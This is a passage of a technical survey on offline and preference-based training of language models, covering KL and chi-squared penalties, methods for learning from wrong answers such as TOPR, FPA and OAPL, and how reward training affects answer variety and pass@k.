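| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8 | 56.5 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3 | 56.1 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0 | 48.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7 | 50.6 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4 | 52.8 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5 | 51.6 |

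The first row uses standard DPO settings, and the difference is well within the noise. χPO's advantage is that it is less sensitive to bad settings. With a penalty ten times weaker, DPO collapsed, while χPO still won about half of its comparisons. Some of that advantage comes from χPO's stronger penalty at the same $\beta$, and the tests did not include larger values of $\beta$ that might have protected DPO. χPO also got worse after four passes at the standard $\beta$. One small model on one task is weak evidence for replacing KL, but Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) build on the method in *SquareχPO*, adapting it to preference labels that are corrupted or protected for privacy.

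### Fast learning under a KL penalty

The earlier results on fast rates are more favourable to KL. For a single prompt with $K$ possible answers and records from the reference policy, Liu reports that researchers have now settled how many records a learner needs for a loss of $\epsilon$. The number is of the same order as Liu's own limit with $H = 1$:

$$\frac{K C^*}{\epsilon\,\max\{\epsilon,\beta\}}$$

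For ten answers, a coverage ratio of 2 and $\epsilon = 0.01$, this comes to 200,000 records with a negligible penalty and 20,000 with $\beta = 0.1$.

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, prove that forward KL also allows learning at the faster $1/\epsilon$ rate. This was harder to show, because forward KL lacks a curvature property that earlier proofs relied on. The best policy also has a different form:

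$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_0(y)}{\lambda - r(y)}$$

Here $\lambda$ is a number slightly above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. The algorithm estimates rewards with lower confidence bounds and sets the estimate for unrecorded answers to zero. It needs the data to give good coverage only of the best penalised policy. The slower $1/\epsilon^2$ rate returns when the KL penalty is weak.

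The pessimism is important because, without it, forward KL with $\beta = 0.1$ would give the worthless rare answer 85 per cent of the time in the four-answer example, even more often than reverse KL does. Zhao and colleagues also assume that the reference policy gives every answer some probability, since forward KL stays finite when a policy moves to answers the reference policy never gives. Their data contain noisy rewards for single answers instead of preferences between two.

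### Why both claims can be true

Huang and colleagues measure true reward without subtracting a penalty, whereas the fast rates concern only the distance from the best penalised policy. With $\beta = 1$ in the four-answer example, choosing the wrong rare answer lowers the penalised objective by only 0.006. But the policy earns a true reward of 0.31, and would have earned only 0.32 with the right rewards, while always giving the ordinary answer earns 0.5.

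Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 removes most of that restraint and most of the protection. The same mistake then lowers the penalised objective by 0.60. This is consistent with the fast-rate theorems. The best penalised policy would give the good rare answer 119 times as often as the reference does, so coverage of that policy is poor, and 100 pairs are far too few for the theorems to give any guarantee.

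Zhao and colleagues' algorithm also differs from DPO in including pessimism. Liu describes a 2025 proof by Wu and colleagues (a different Wu from the one on the BRAC team) that a learner can do without pessimism on preference data if the KL penalty is strong enough. However, the guarantee weakens by a factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards divided by $\beta$. For rewards between 0 and 1, e raised to that ratio is 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ and 22,026 at $\beta = 0.1$. So the KL penalty can be cautious enough when developers want only a modest change from a good reference policy. To move further on limited data, they need some additional allowance for uncertainty.

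### Online against offline preference training

A developer could also keep the KL penalty and let the model write new answers during training. In ordinary online reinforcement learning, trying new actions helps because the agent receives true rewards for them. In preference training, however, a model trained on the same fixed comparisons usually labels the new answers, so they add no new human judgements.

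Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, found that training online still helps. They used the IPO loss for both online and offline training, so that only the source of the answers differed. They compared models at equal KL divergence from the reference, treating a separate preference model's judgments as the ground truth. Both methods eventually overoptimised, but on all four tasks (summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat), online training generally did better at a given KL divergence and reached a higher peak. The gains were larger on summarisation and helpfulness. The result is more convincing because they had searched over settings for the offline method but barely tuned the online one.

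They then tested several explanations for the gap. Online training produces more varied answers, but neither this broader coverage nor the quality of the offline answers convincingly explained the gap. The loss wasn't the main cause either, since the gap remained when they replaced the loss that compares two answers with one closer to supervised fine-tuning. Using larger models did not close the gap. Models trained offline were better at telling which of two answers people would prefer, but worse at writing answers.

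Offline data did help when its answers resembled those of the model at the start of training. Training on such data resembles the first stage of online training, and the result suggests that coverage matters mainly for answers the model is likely to write, with general variety being less useful. The experiments don't quantify how much coverage and the loss each contribute, and Tang and colleagues caution that they did not use the strongest models of the time.

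*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) summarises a theoretical result by Song and colleagues that offline methods such as DPO need data covering every policy the model might adopt, while online methods need coverage of only the best policy. Song and colleagues' hybrid method, HyPO, keeps DPO's loss on the recorded pairs but samples answers from the current model to measure its reverse KL. In the earlier example with one unseen answer, this reverse KL term would penalise the second result more than the first. HyPO needs extra computation to generate the answers but no new preference labels.

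The χPO experiment changed the loss but not the data. In this small test, the new loss made offline training safer, as its worst win rate was far higher than DPO's worst, but its best was less than a point higher than DPO's best. Tang and colleagues' online training raised peak performance as well.

Chen and colleagues combine both approaches in ComPO. For pairs with similar answers, where DPO is most prone to displacement, it makes small random changes to the model and checks whether each one makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. It then moves the model in the direction that the successful changes suggest. An online version also samples unlabelled answers to control the reverse KL. They report improvements over existing direct methods on models from five families. However, their guarantee for the online version still assumes that the data cover the policies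 near the reference, which limiting the KL divergence does not ensure.

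## How can a language model learn from recorded failures without becoming unstable?

Filtered fine-tuning discards all of a language model's wrong answers. If the model solves a problem one time in ten, nine-tenths of the computing used to generate answers to that problem teaches it nothing, even though the wrong answers contain the mistakes it needs to stop making. Training can instead make right answers more probable and wrong answers less probable, but doing this on fixed data can ruin the model.

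### Why pushing answers down can diverge

REINFORCE, the oldest policy-gradient method, changes an answer's log-probability in proportion to its reward. Suppose a right answer has a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, and $\mu$ is the policy that wrote the recorded answers. REINFORCE without any correction then maximises

$$\sum_{\text{right } y} \mu(y)\log\pi(y) \;-\; \sum_{\text{wrong } y}\mu(y)\log\pi(y)$$

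Positive-only training is stable because the first sum has a maximum, which the model reaches by giving only the right answers, in their recorded proportions. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* that the second has no maximum, because the logarithm of a probability has no lower bound. Cutting a wrong answer's probability from one in 100 to one in 10,000 lowers its log-probability by 4.6, and cutting it to one in a million lowers it by another 4.6.

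The gradient makes the instability worse, because the slope of $\log\pi$ is $1/\pi$, which rises from 10 at a probability of 0.1 to 1,000 at a probability of 0.001. When a model trains on its own fresh answers, the problem corrects itself because the model rarely writes an answer that it has made improbable, but a fixed dataset keeps supplying that answer at the same rate.

A neural network uses the same parameters to produce every answer, and right and wrong solutions to a maths problem share much of their text. If the policy were instead a table with a separate entry for each answer, the wrong answer's probability would simply approach zero. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (Oh, Choi and colleagues, 2025) found that the updates from good and bad examples opposed each other much more strongly on maths problems than on film reviews or assistant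 dialogues, and that on maths problems the gradients from wrong answers were consistently larger. Lowering the probability of wrong solutions therefore also lowered the probability of right ones.

Le Roux and colleagues showed the resulting collapse with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. They had it write 16 answers to each of 7,473 school maths questions, then trained it on those answers in a single pass. With uncorrected REINFORCE, accuracy rose at first and then fell, and by the end most of the model's output was degenerate. Training only on the right answers was stable but ended with much lower accuracy than their proposed method.

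### Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE

That method, TOPR, treats right answers as fine-tuning does and gives wrong answers a weight that shrinks as the model abandons them:

$$\sum_{\text{right } y}\mu(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\;-\;\sum_{\text{wrong } y}\mu(y)\,\min\!\left\{\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)},\,1\right\}\nabla\log\pi(y)$$

Suppose a wrong answer had a probability of 0.1 when the model wrote it and now has a probability of 0.001. Its weight is the ratio of the new probability to the old, 0.01, which cancels the hundredfold rise in the slope. Le Roux and colleagues prove that the objective has an upper limit if the weight can fall to zero, but not if wrong answers always keep some minimum weight. Right answers aren't weighted by this ratio, because a right answer with a low probability under the current model would then have almost no influence.

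TOPR clearly beat DPO on the school maths questions. It also beat PPO, which soon stopped improving. TOPR's advantage over positive-only training came mainly from questions the model had rarely or never answered correctly.

The best balance between the two kinds of answer was surprising. Subtracting a baseline $c$ from every reward gives right answers a weight of $1-c$ and wrong ones $1+c$. If a share $p$ of the answers are right, their effective share becomes

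$$\tilde p = \frac{p(1-c)}{p(1-c)+(1-p)(1+c)}$$

If half the answers in a dataset are right, a baseline of 0.7 reduces their effective share to 15 per cent. TOPR worked best when the effective share was 10 to 20 per cent, whether the actual share was 10 or 50 per cent, and accuracy dropped markedly when the effective share was above 50 per cent. Le Roux and colleagues therefore tried keeping only one right answer per problem and filling the rest of the dataset with wrong ones. Over several rounds on the school questions, accuracy reached 79.6 per cent with this method, compared with 75.4 per cent with ordinary sampling. The method helped less in the early rounds on harder problems, where right answers were scarce.

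The cap on the weight helps prevent training from damaging the model in harsher conditions. Under the default settings, results were just as good without it. But when 60 per cent of the answers were wrong and the researchers loosened a separate limit on the size of each update, training without the cap raised the share of faulty output from 12 to 31 per cent. TOPR, which uses the cap, still improved the model.

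### Asymmetric REINFORCE

Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, leave out the ratio and change only the baseline $V$:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[(r(y)-V)\log\pi(y)\big]$$

With rewards of 0 and 1, setting $V$ to 0 gives positive-only training, and setting it to 1 trains on failures alone. In on-policy training, the baseline reduces noise without changing the average update. On recorded data, it changes which policy the training ends with. Their formula for that policy, applied to the 100-record example with the recorded averages as rewards, gives:

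| Baseline | A | B | C | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74% | 22% | 4% | 0.29 |
| 0.1 | 63% | 31% | 6% | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0% | 82% | 18% | 0.55 |
| 0.22 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.60 |

The lucky action C drops out before B because each action's pull depends on its share of the records as well as its reward.

A higher baseline helps here, but it also permanently eliminates actions. Arnal and colleagues prove that the model can choose from fewer actions as the baseline rises, and that usually only one remains once the baseline reaches the average recorded reward. In their simulation with 100 actions, the remaining action was not the best one, and further rounds of training could not recover the others. After 40 rounds, training with baselines of 0.5 or less also produced higher rewards than training with baselines just below the average of 0.54.

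Arnal and colleagues trained Llama 8B on competition problems with rewards of 1 and −1, refreshing the data every 250 steps. All seven runs that used the average reward as the baseline collapsed, but lowering the baseline by 0.1 kept training stable. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) later compared Asymmetric REINFORCE with GRPO, a widely used method that compares each answer's reward with the average reward for several answers to the same question. On data from older models, Asymmetric REINFORCE averaged 48.4 over seven maths tests and GRPO averaged 46.4, though GRPO scored higher on three of the seven.

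*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) gives a simple account of why the lower baseline helps. If $\bar r$ is the average reward and $\delta$ the amount by which the baseline drops, then

$$(r-\bar r+\delta)\log\pi(y) = (r-\bar r)\log\pi(y)+\delta\log\pi(y)$$

The last term is behaviour cloning on every recorded answer, right or wrong. It stabilises training by weakly encouraging the model to stay close to all the data.

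Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) prove in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* that this term also acts as pessimism when the objective includes a KL penalty. With the shift, their guarantee requires good coverage only of the policy that the learner has to match, rather than of every policy the model could represent. In their theorem, the right shift shrinks as one over the square root of the number of prompts, so a fixed shift of 0.1 is a rule of thumb.

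Asymmetric REINFORCE gives successes extra weight, while TOPR did best when most of the data were failures. The difference is probably because TOPR reduces a failure's weight as the model becomes less likely to produce it, so a dataset can contain many failures without making training unstable. Asymmetric REINFORCE gives a failure the same weight throughout training.

### Future Policy Approximation

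TOPR reduces a failure's weight only after its probability has fallen, and by then the text it shares with right answers may have suffered too. Oh and colleagues see the same delay in a simpler offline method that multiplies each answer's gradient by its current probability, averaged geometrically over its tokens. Their method, FPA, uses a forecast of that probability instead:

$$\hat\pi \;\propto\; \pi^{\,1+\lambda}\,\pi_0^{\,-\lambda}$$

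Here $\pi_0$ is the model before training and $\lambda$ sets how far ahead the forecast extends. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and the wrong one has fallen from its starting probability of 0.5 to 0.4. At $\lambda=2$ its forecast is 0.23, so the program reduces the push against it early. A right token that has risen from 0.5 to 0.6 has a forecast of 0.77 and gets a stronger push upwards.

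The forecast assumes that training keeps moving the model in roughly the same direction. Oh and colleagues checked this by extrapolating from step 5,000 and comparing the result with the actual model at step 20,000. The KL divergence between the two was 0.67, compared with 12.69 between the step-5,000 and step-20,000 models.

The table gives average accuracy on seven groups of maths tests after training on eight recorded answers per problem:

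| Model | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Current probability | FPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 38.8 | 40.8 | 47.9 | 46.3 | 51.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43.6 | 45.7 | 45.6 | 47.4 | 49.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 29.6 | 29.0 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 30.9 |

The gain was large for the first model but small for the third, which had already been fine-tuned extensively. On programming tests, FPA scored only about one point higher than weighting by the current probability.

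Further tests on the first model support the explanation. Using the forecast only for wrong answers raised the average from 46.3 to 47.9. Using it only for right answers made the model collapse to 18.6, because the right answers' probabilities were falling and the forecast reduced their weight further. Halving the penalty for wrong answers throughout training lowered the average slightly, to 45.1, so the timing of the reduction matters. With a KL penalty, the average reached 48.4. In much longer runs, accuracy under the current-probability method dropped sharply at around 14,000 steps, whereas FPA stayed fairly stable.

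FPA took about three hours, including data generation, to reach 73 per cent on one standard test. DAPO, the online method mentioned earlier, took about 17 hours on the same hardware.

### Why large-scale training is partly offline

Most developers of reasoning models use online reinforcement learning, but the model often trains on answers from an older copy of itself. Writing long answers is slow, so separate machines generate them while others update the model, and the copies on the generating machines lag behind. Zhang notes that the lag is longest for agents, whose episodes can last minutes and depend on outside tools. The generating and training policies can differ even without a lag, because the software that generates text and the software that trains the model may calculate different probabilities from identical weights.

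The standard correction is a clipped importance weight, which PPO and GRPO both use. For each token, let $\rho$ be its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the older copy, and let $A$ be the answer's advantage. The program maximises

$$\min\big\{\rho A,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big\}$$

where clip keeps $\rho$ within the stated range. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, a token in a good answer stops contributing once it is 1.2 times as likely as before, and a token in a bad answer stops once it is 0.8 times as likely. This prevents the endless push against failures, but it also limits how much the model can learn from each batch. In Le Roux and colleagues' experiment, PPO stalled because most of the data soon fell outside the range.

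*LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (Ritter, Oertell and colleagues, 2026) describes another weakness. On the first update, $\rho$ is 1 everywhere and nothing is clipped, so one large step can move the model far from where it started, and clipping does not bring it back. When the lag is long, the importance weights also become noisy. Developers respond by deleting tokens or whole answers with extreme ratios, which again throws data away.

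*ASymPO* (2026) shows that when the loss leaves out the older copy's probabilities altogether, successes and failures can enter it at different scales. Their advantages still add up to zero, but their effects on the model no longer balance, and training becomes unstable.

### Regression without importance weights

A regression can use the older copy's probabilities without multiplying any gradient by a ratio. The best policy under a reverse-KL penalty satisfies the equation behind DPO, here with the older copy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ as the reference:

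$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)} = r(y)-V^*,\qquad V^*=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta}\big]$$

DPO removes the unknown constant by comparing two answers. With several scored answers to the same prompt, a program can estimate $V^*$ directly from their average and then fit the equation by least squares:

$$\min_\pi\;\sum_i\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i)}-\big(r_i-\hat V^*\big)\right)^2$$

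Suppose two of eight answers are right, with a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and $\beta$ is 0.5. Then $\hat V^*$ is 0.48. The target probability is 2.85 times the old one for each right answer and 0.385 times for each wrong answer. The total probability of the right answers rises from 25 to 71 per cent. If a wrong answer's probability falls below its target, the squared error pushes it back up, so training does not keep driving it towards zero.

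*Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (Brantley, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced this approach as A*-PO. The method estimates $V^*$ once, from eight answers per problem by the starting model, then trains on one fresh answer per problem. With a 7-billion-parameter model, A*-PO scored 76.2 on a standard maths test after 11 hours, while GRPO scored 73.2 and PPO 74.4 after about 20 hours each. With two smaller models, the three methods scored about the same. Only the estimate of $V^*$ used old data. When Oh and colleagues ran A*-PO entirely offline, it averaged 44.8 on Qwen3-4B-Base, below DPO's 47.9.

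OAPL, Ritter and colleagues' method, uses stale answers for the regression too. An older copy of the model writes the answers and serves as the reference. After a set number of updates, the program replaces this copy with the current model and discards the old answers. On three maths competitions, OAPL beat GRPO even though OAPL's copy was up to 50 updates old and GRPO's was at most one update old. Training also remained stable with a copy up to 100 updates old.

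A programming test was closer to true offline learning. Ritter and colleagues had a 14-billion-parameter model write eight answers to each problem, dropped the problems it never solved, and trained it for about 400 updates without refreshing the data. They then repeated the process once with 4,000 problems and four passes. The resulting model matched or slightly beat DeepCoder, a public model trained from the same starting point with a version of GRPO, and used about 200,000 answers compared with DeepCoder's 650,000. The comparison slightly favours OAPL, because Ritter and colleagues reported the best of four checkpoints and could not reproduce DeepCoder's published score.

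### The baseline decides how cautious the target is

According to the derivation of OAPL, the model should approach $\pi^*$, with its exponential weights. In practice, Ritter and colleagues used a large temperature (1 or 5) to calculate $\hat V^*$ and a small one (0.01 or 0.001) in the regression, although the derivation includes no reason for using two different values.

Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic*, found one by working out which policy the regression really leads to. For any advantage $A$ in place of $r-\hat V^*$, the ratio $\rho$ between an answer's new and old probability satisfies

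$$\log\rho+\tau\rho=\frac{A}{\beta}$$

At $\tau=1$ this has the same form as the equation behind χPO, the method with the chi-squared penalty. The value of $\tau$ is whatever makes the new probabilities add up to 1, which depends on the baseline. The regression has a separate target for each answer, equal to $e^{A/\beta}$ times the answer's old probability. If these targets add up to more than 1, $\tau$ is positive, and the model falls short of its targets most for the answers with the highest advantages. If they add up to exactly 1, $\tau$ is zero and the weights are again exponential. If they add up to less than 1, $\tau$ is negative, and the model favours high-scoring answers even more steeply than the exponential does.

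Sakhi and colleagues prove that OAPL with a single temperature is aggressive. With only a few answers per prompt, the estimate of $V^*$ varies from group to group, and the average targets add up to less than 1. A larger temperature lowers the baseline from near the best reward in the group to near the average. This raises every advantage and makes the target cautious again, which would explain why OAPL works better with two temperatures.

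They propose reaching the cautious side directly, with

$$A_i = r_i-\bar r+\beta$$

which guarantees that $\tau$ is at least 1. This is again a lowered baseline, as in Asymmetric REINFORCE, but the size of the shift now follows from the penalty. In the 100-record example, with the recorded averages as rewards, the two targets compare as follows:

| $\beta$ | Exponential: chance of C | True reward | Shifted baseline: chance of C | True reward |
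|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 0.35 | 3% | 0.28 |
| 0.05 | over 99% | 0.30 | 10% | 0.38 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 0.30 | 19% | 0.53 |

With a strong penalty, the caution costs some reward. With a weak one, it stops the policy from betting everything on one lucky record.

In experiments with Qwen3-8B and groups of four answers, the shifted baseline was stable at all three values of $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.001, whereas OAPL collapsed at the smaller ones. The shifted baseline again gave higher and steadier accuracy when the older copy lagged by 32, 128 or 256 updates. These results support the theory about baselines, but OAPL used a single temperature in these tests, so they don't show that the shifted baseline beats OAPL as Ritter and colleagues ran it.

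### Which step went wrong?

A score for the whole answer doesn't show which step was wrong. Suppose a model has a 40 per cent chance of solving a problem, and its first step raises the chance to 60 per cent. An arithmetic slip then lowers it to 10 per cent, and the final answer is wrong. All the methods described so far would make the whole answer less likely, including the good first step.

Step-level value learning is meant to assess each step of an answer separately. Implicit language Q-learning (ILQL), from 2022, uses IQL's lopsided regression to learn Q-values and state values for each token from recorded rewards. It then raises or lowers a behaviour-cloned model's token probabilities according to the difference between the two values. ILQL needs no new answers from the model, but its networks have to learn accurate values for a very large number of possible texts.

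OREO, from 2024, trains a value network and the language model together. When only the final answer earns a reward, the best policy under the KL penalty satisfies the following equation at each earlier step:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_0(a|s)} = V(s')-V(s)$$

Here $s$ is the text before the step, $s'$ is the text after it, and $V$ is the value under the penalised objective. If we use the percentages above as rough values and set $\beta$ to 0.5, the first step should become about 1.5 times as likely as under the reference model, and the slip 0.37 times as likely. The model can therefore learn from a good step as well as a bad one in the same failed answer.

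Adding this equation over all the steps, including the last, gives the whole-answer equation that A*-PO and OAPL fit. Those methods fix only the total change in log-probability, here −0.8, and not how it is divided among the steps. Cao and colleagues prove the closely related result that a policy-gradient update with a KL penalty, and with the group's average penalised return as its baseline, leads to the same policy as minimising the Bellman error summed over the whole answer. So these methods already learn values in a sense, using the policy's log-probabilities in place of a value network, but they don't compute a separate error for each step.

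The proof requires deterministic transitions, but transitions are often random when agents use outside tools. The derivation of Zhang's token-level method, KLPO, allows for random tool outputs. KLPO calculates its update from final rewards without a value network, and it needs only one attempt per prompt, which is useful when each attempt takes minutes. Randomness in the final reward still adds noise to the updates.

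Labelling individual steps doesn't remove the interference between right and wrong text. On a dataset that marks a preferred and a rejected next step in each solution, Oh and colleagues' FPA averaged 47.3, compared with 44.8 for weighting by the current probability and 44.2 for DPO. All three methods scored lower than they did with whole answers written by the model itself, perhaps because other models had written the steps.

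### Does stitching matter for agents?

Stitching together parts of different attempts helps little with a single maths answer. The state is the whole text so far, so two attempts almost never share a state after their first few words. A value network can join them only if it treats different texts as equivalent when they have reached the same point in the problem.

Agents have more to gain, because different histories can lead to the same state, as with the robot and the drawer. One attempt to repair a program might find the faulty file and then break it, while another starts with that file open and repairs it. A value network can credit the search in the first attempt with the success of the second, whereas a method that scores whole attempts will make the search less likely because the first attempt failed.

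There is still little evidence for this advantage in language models. The results for TOPR, FPA and OAPL all come from problems with one final answer, where stitching is hardly needed. In the robot experiments, ordinary value learning struggled on very long tasks because errors built up along the chain of estimates, and an agent's task can involve thousands of tokens. A developer who can run the agent again can more simply restart from the point where the file is open and let the current model continue. Stitching matters most when that is impossible, for example when the records come from real customers or from a website that has since changed.

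## Does favouring high-reward answers cost a language model its variety and earlier skills?

Training a language model on rewards can leave it with fewer distinct good answers, which matters to a chemist who wants several different candidate molecules or a programmer who can test a hundred attempts and keep whichever one works. It can also weaken abilities that the training task does not reward, which matters to anyone who uses the model for more than one task.

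In most experiments on the loss of variety and earlier skills, the model writes new answers during training, so the results apply only indirectly to fixed datasets. With a fixed dataset, training still includes a rare good answer even after the model has stopped writing it.

### How accuracy can rise while pass@k falls

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, it equals $1-(1-p)^k$. Here is an invented example with three problems:

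| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problem, success per attempt | 50% | 95% |
| Medium problem, success per attempt | 30% | 80% |
| Hard problem, success per attempt | 2% | 0% |
| Average pass@1 | 27% | 58% |
| Average pass@8 | 70% | 67% |
| Average pass@128 | 97% | 67% |

Average accuracy, or pass@1, more than doubles. But the trained model never solves the hard problem in any number of attempts, while the untrained model usually solves it within 128.

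Pass@k measures variety only indirectly, because a model that always gave the same correct solution to each problem would have a perfect score. A high pass@k is also of little practical use unless a person or program can identify the correct attempt.

### Does reinforcement learning narrow the base model's range?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. For mathematics, they compared base models, which have had only pretraining, with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems that a program can mark. The models were Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The trained versions solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models solved more when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter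 base model scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. Tests on programming and visual problems gave similar results.

In a more controlled experiment, training raised accuracy on the training problems from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while pass@256 steadily fell.

More attempts also mean more lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school maths problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model to 23 of its 25. The base model was also likely to write the trained model's solutions. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning made the models more reliable at finding solutions they could already produce, without teaching them new kinds of reasoning. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, raised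 pass@k at every $k$.

They tried several remedies. Sampling 32 answers per problem instead of eight during training helped slightly. Making the trained model's output as random as the base model's also helped a little but did not close the gap. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower.

A model's answers may become less varied partly because it trains on newly sampled attempts. Suppose it solves a problem 2 per cent of the time and makes eight attempts each time the problem comes up. All eight will fail 85 per cent of the time, leaving no success to reinforce, while updates from easier problems change the same network. Filtered fine-tuning on a fixed collection of correct answers would keep training the model on any rare solution in that collection.

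These results cover public training methods from early 2025 and do not establish a limit on what reinforcement learning can do. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change the outcome. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on a planned progression of problems, called a curriculum, can take a model beyond its base model's abilities. Trained models also tend to outperform their base models when $k$ is modest. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that training without a KL penalty raised a 30-billion-parameter model's pass@16 on the AIME 2024 competition from 35.3 to 53.1 per cent.

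### Why the objective itself can favour one answer

A common explanation for lost variety is the direction of the KL penalty. Forward KL, unlike reverse KL, penalises a model for dropping answers, so it should preserve variety. In *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training*, Jha, Liao and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction, describing supervised fine-tuning as covering all the recorded behaviour and reinforcement learning as seeking out its peaks.

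The rule works when a limited policy has to imitate a fixed distribution, as with the drivers who steer left or right around an obstacle. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that it does not carry over neatly to training on rewards. There, the penalty helps to determine which distribution the model is trying to reach in the first place. Under reverse KL, the best policy gives two answers probabilities in the ratio

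$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_0(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_2)}\,e^{(r_1-r_2)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the reference policy. A small difference in reward can therefore become an enormous difference in probability. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference policy, with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, and there are no others. The table shows how often the best policy gives the slightly worse answer. The last column uses the formula for forward KL from the section on preference data.

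| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 27% | 29% |
| 0.01 | 0.005% | 4.8% |
| 0.001 | practically 0% | 0.5% |

At a penalty weight of 0.1, the direction of the KL penalty hardly matters. With weaker penalties, forward KL keeps more probability on the second answer than reverse KL does, but both give nearly all of it to the first. In this example, whether the model keeps using both answers regularly depends more on the penalty's strength than on its direction.

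A different problem arises when two answers have equal rewards, because the exponential is then 1 and the answers keep their original ratio. Suppose the reference policy gives a common correct solution 40 per cent of the time, a rare correct one 0.4 per cent of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. With a very weak penalty, the best policy gives the common solution 99 per cent of the time and the rare one 1 per cent. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that lowering $\beta$ further cannot make the rare solution more likely relative to the common one.

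This explains why the trained model's answers vary little, but not why its pass@k falls below the base model's. The rare solution has risen from 0.4 to 1 per cent, and every correct answer likewise becomes more likely when rewards are either right or wrong. A model that reached the best policy exactly would therefore never have a lower pass@k than the base model on its training problems. The decline that Yue and colleagues measured must come from imperfect training, such as missed solutions and interference between problems.

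GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, MARA, changes the rewards. It picks as an anchor a good answer that the reference policy often gives, then raises the reward of rarer good answers until the best policy would give them all equally often. In the example, with $\beta = 0.1$, the rare solution needs a bonus of $0.1 \times \log 100$, or 0.46. MARA improved both quality and variety in language models and in a model that designs molecules, and it worked with either direction of KL. But rarer answers get larger bonuses, so an unusual answer that the scorer wrongly accepts would benefit most.

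*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the collapse to the objective rather than the KL penalty, which it says only opposes the pressure to collapse. Its method divides each outcome's reward by its probability under the current model. A correct outcome that appears half as often as another with the same reward is then reinforced twice as strongly each time it appears, so the two end up equally likely. The method aims to make probabilities proportional to reward, so an outcome with half the reward of another would still appear half as often.

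### Experiments that compare the two directions

Experiments have not settled which direction works better. Yao and colleagues found reverse KL better for mathematical reasoning, and He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, found it better for training a helpful assistant. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, found forward KL better for protecting rare but useful words. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) also favours forward KL, or a symmetric alternative called Jensen–Shannon divergence. All four train on newly written answers, but they differ in much else:

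| Study | Models | What the penalty keeps the model near | Measure | Better direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | The original model | Pass@16 | Mostly reverse |
| He and colleagues | Qwen2, 7 billion | The model's own recent version | Score from an AI judge | Reverse |
| Huang, Xu and colleagues | Qwen3, 14 billion | A filtered copy of the current model | Average accuracy | Forward |
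| *The Choice of Divergence* | Llama and Qwen, 7 to 32 billion | The original model | Pass@1 and pass@k | Forward |

In the experiment by Yao and colleagues, reverse KL averaged 52.4 over six maths benchmarks and forward KL averaged 47.8, though forward KL did better on AIME 2025, by 18.9 to 11.8. They suggest that forward KL keeps the output more random than mathematics requires. But the result depended on how they calculated the penalty. When they subtracted a rough average from the penalty, reverse KL fell to 47.9 and forward KL to 46.4. This lowered the reverse KL score about as much as switching to forward KL had.

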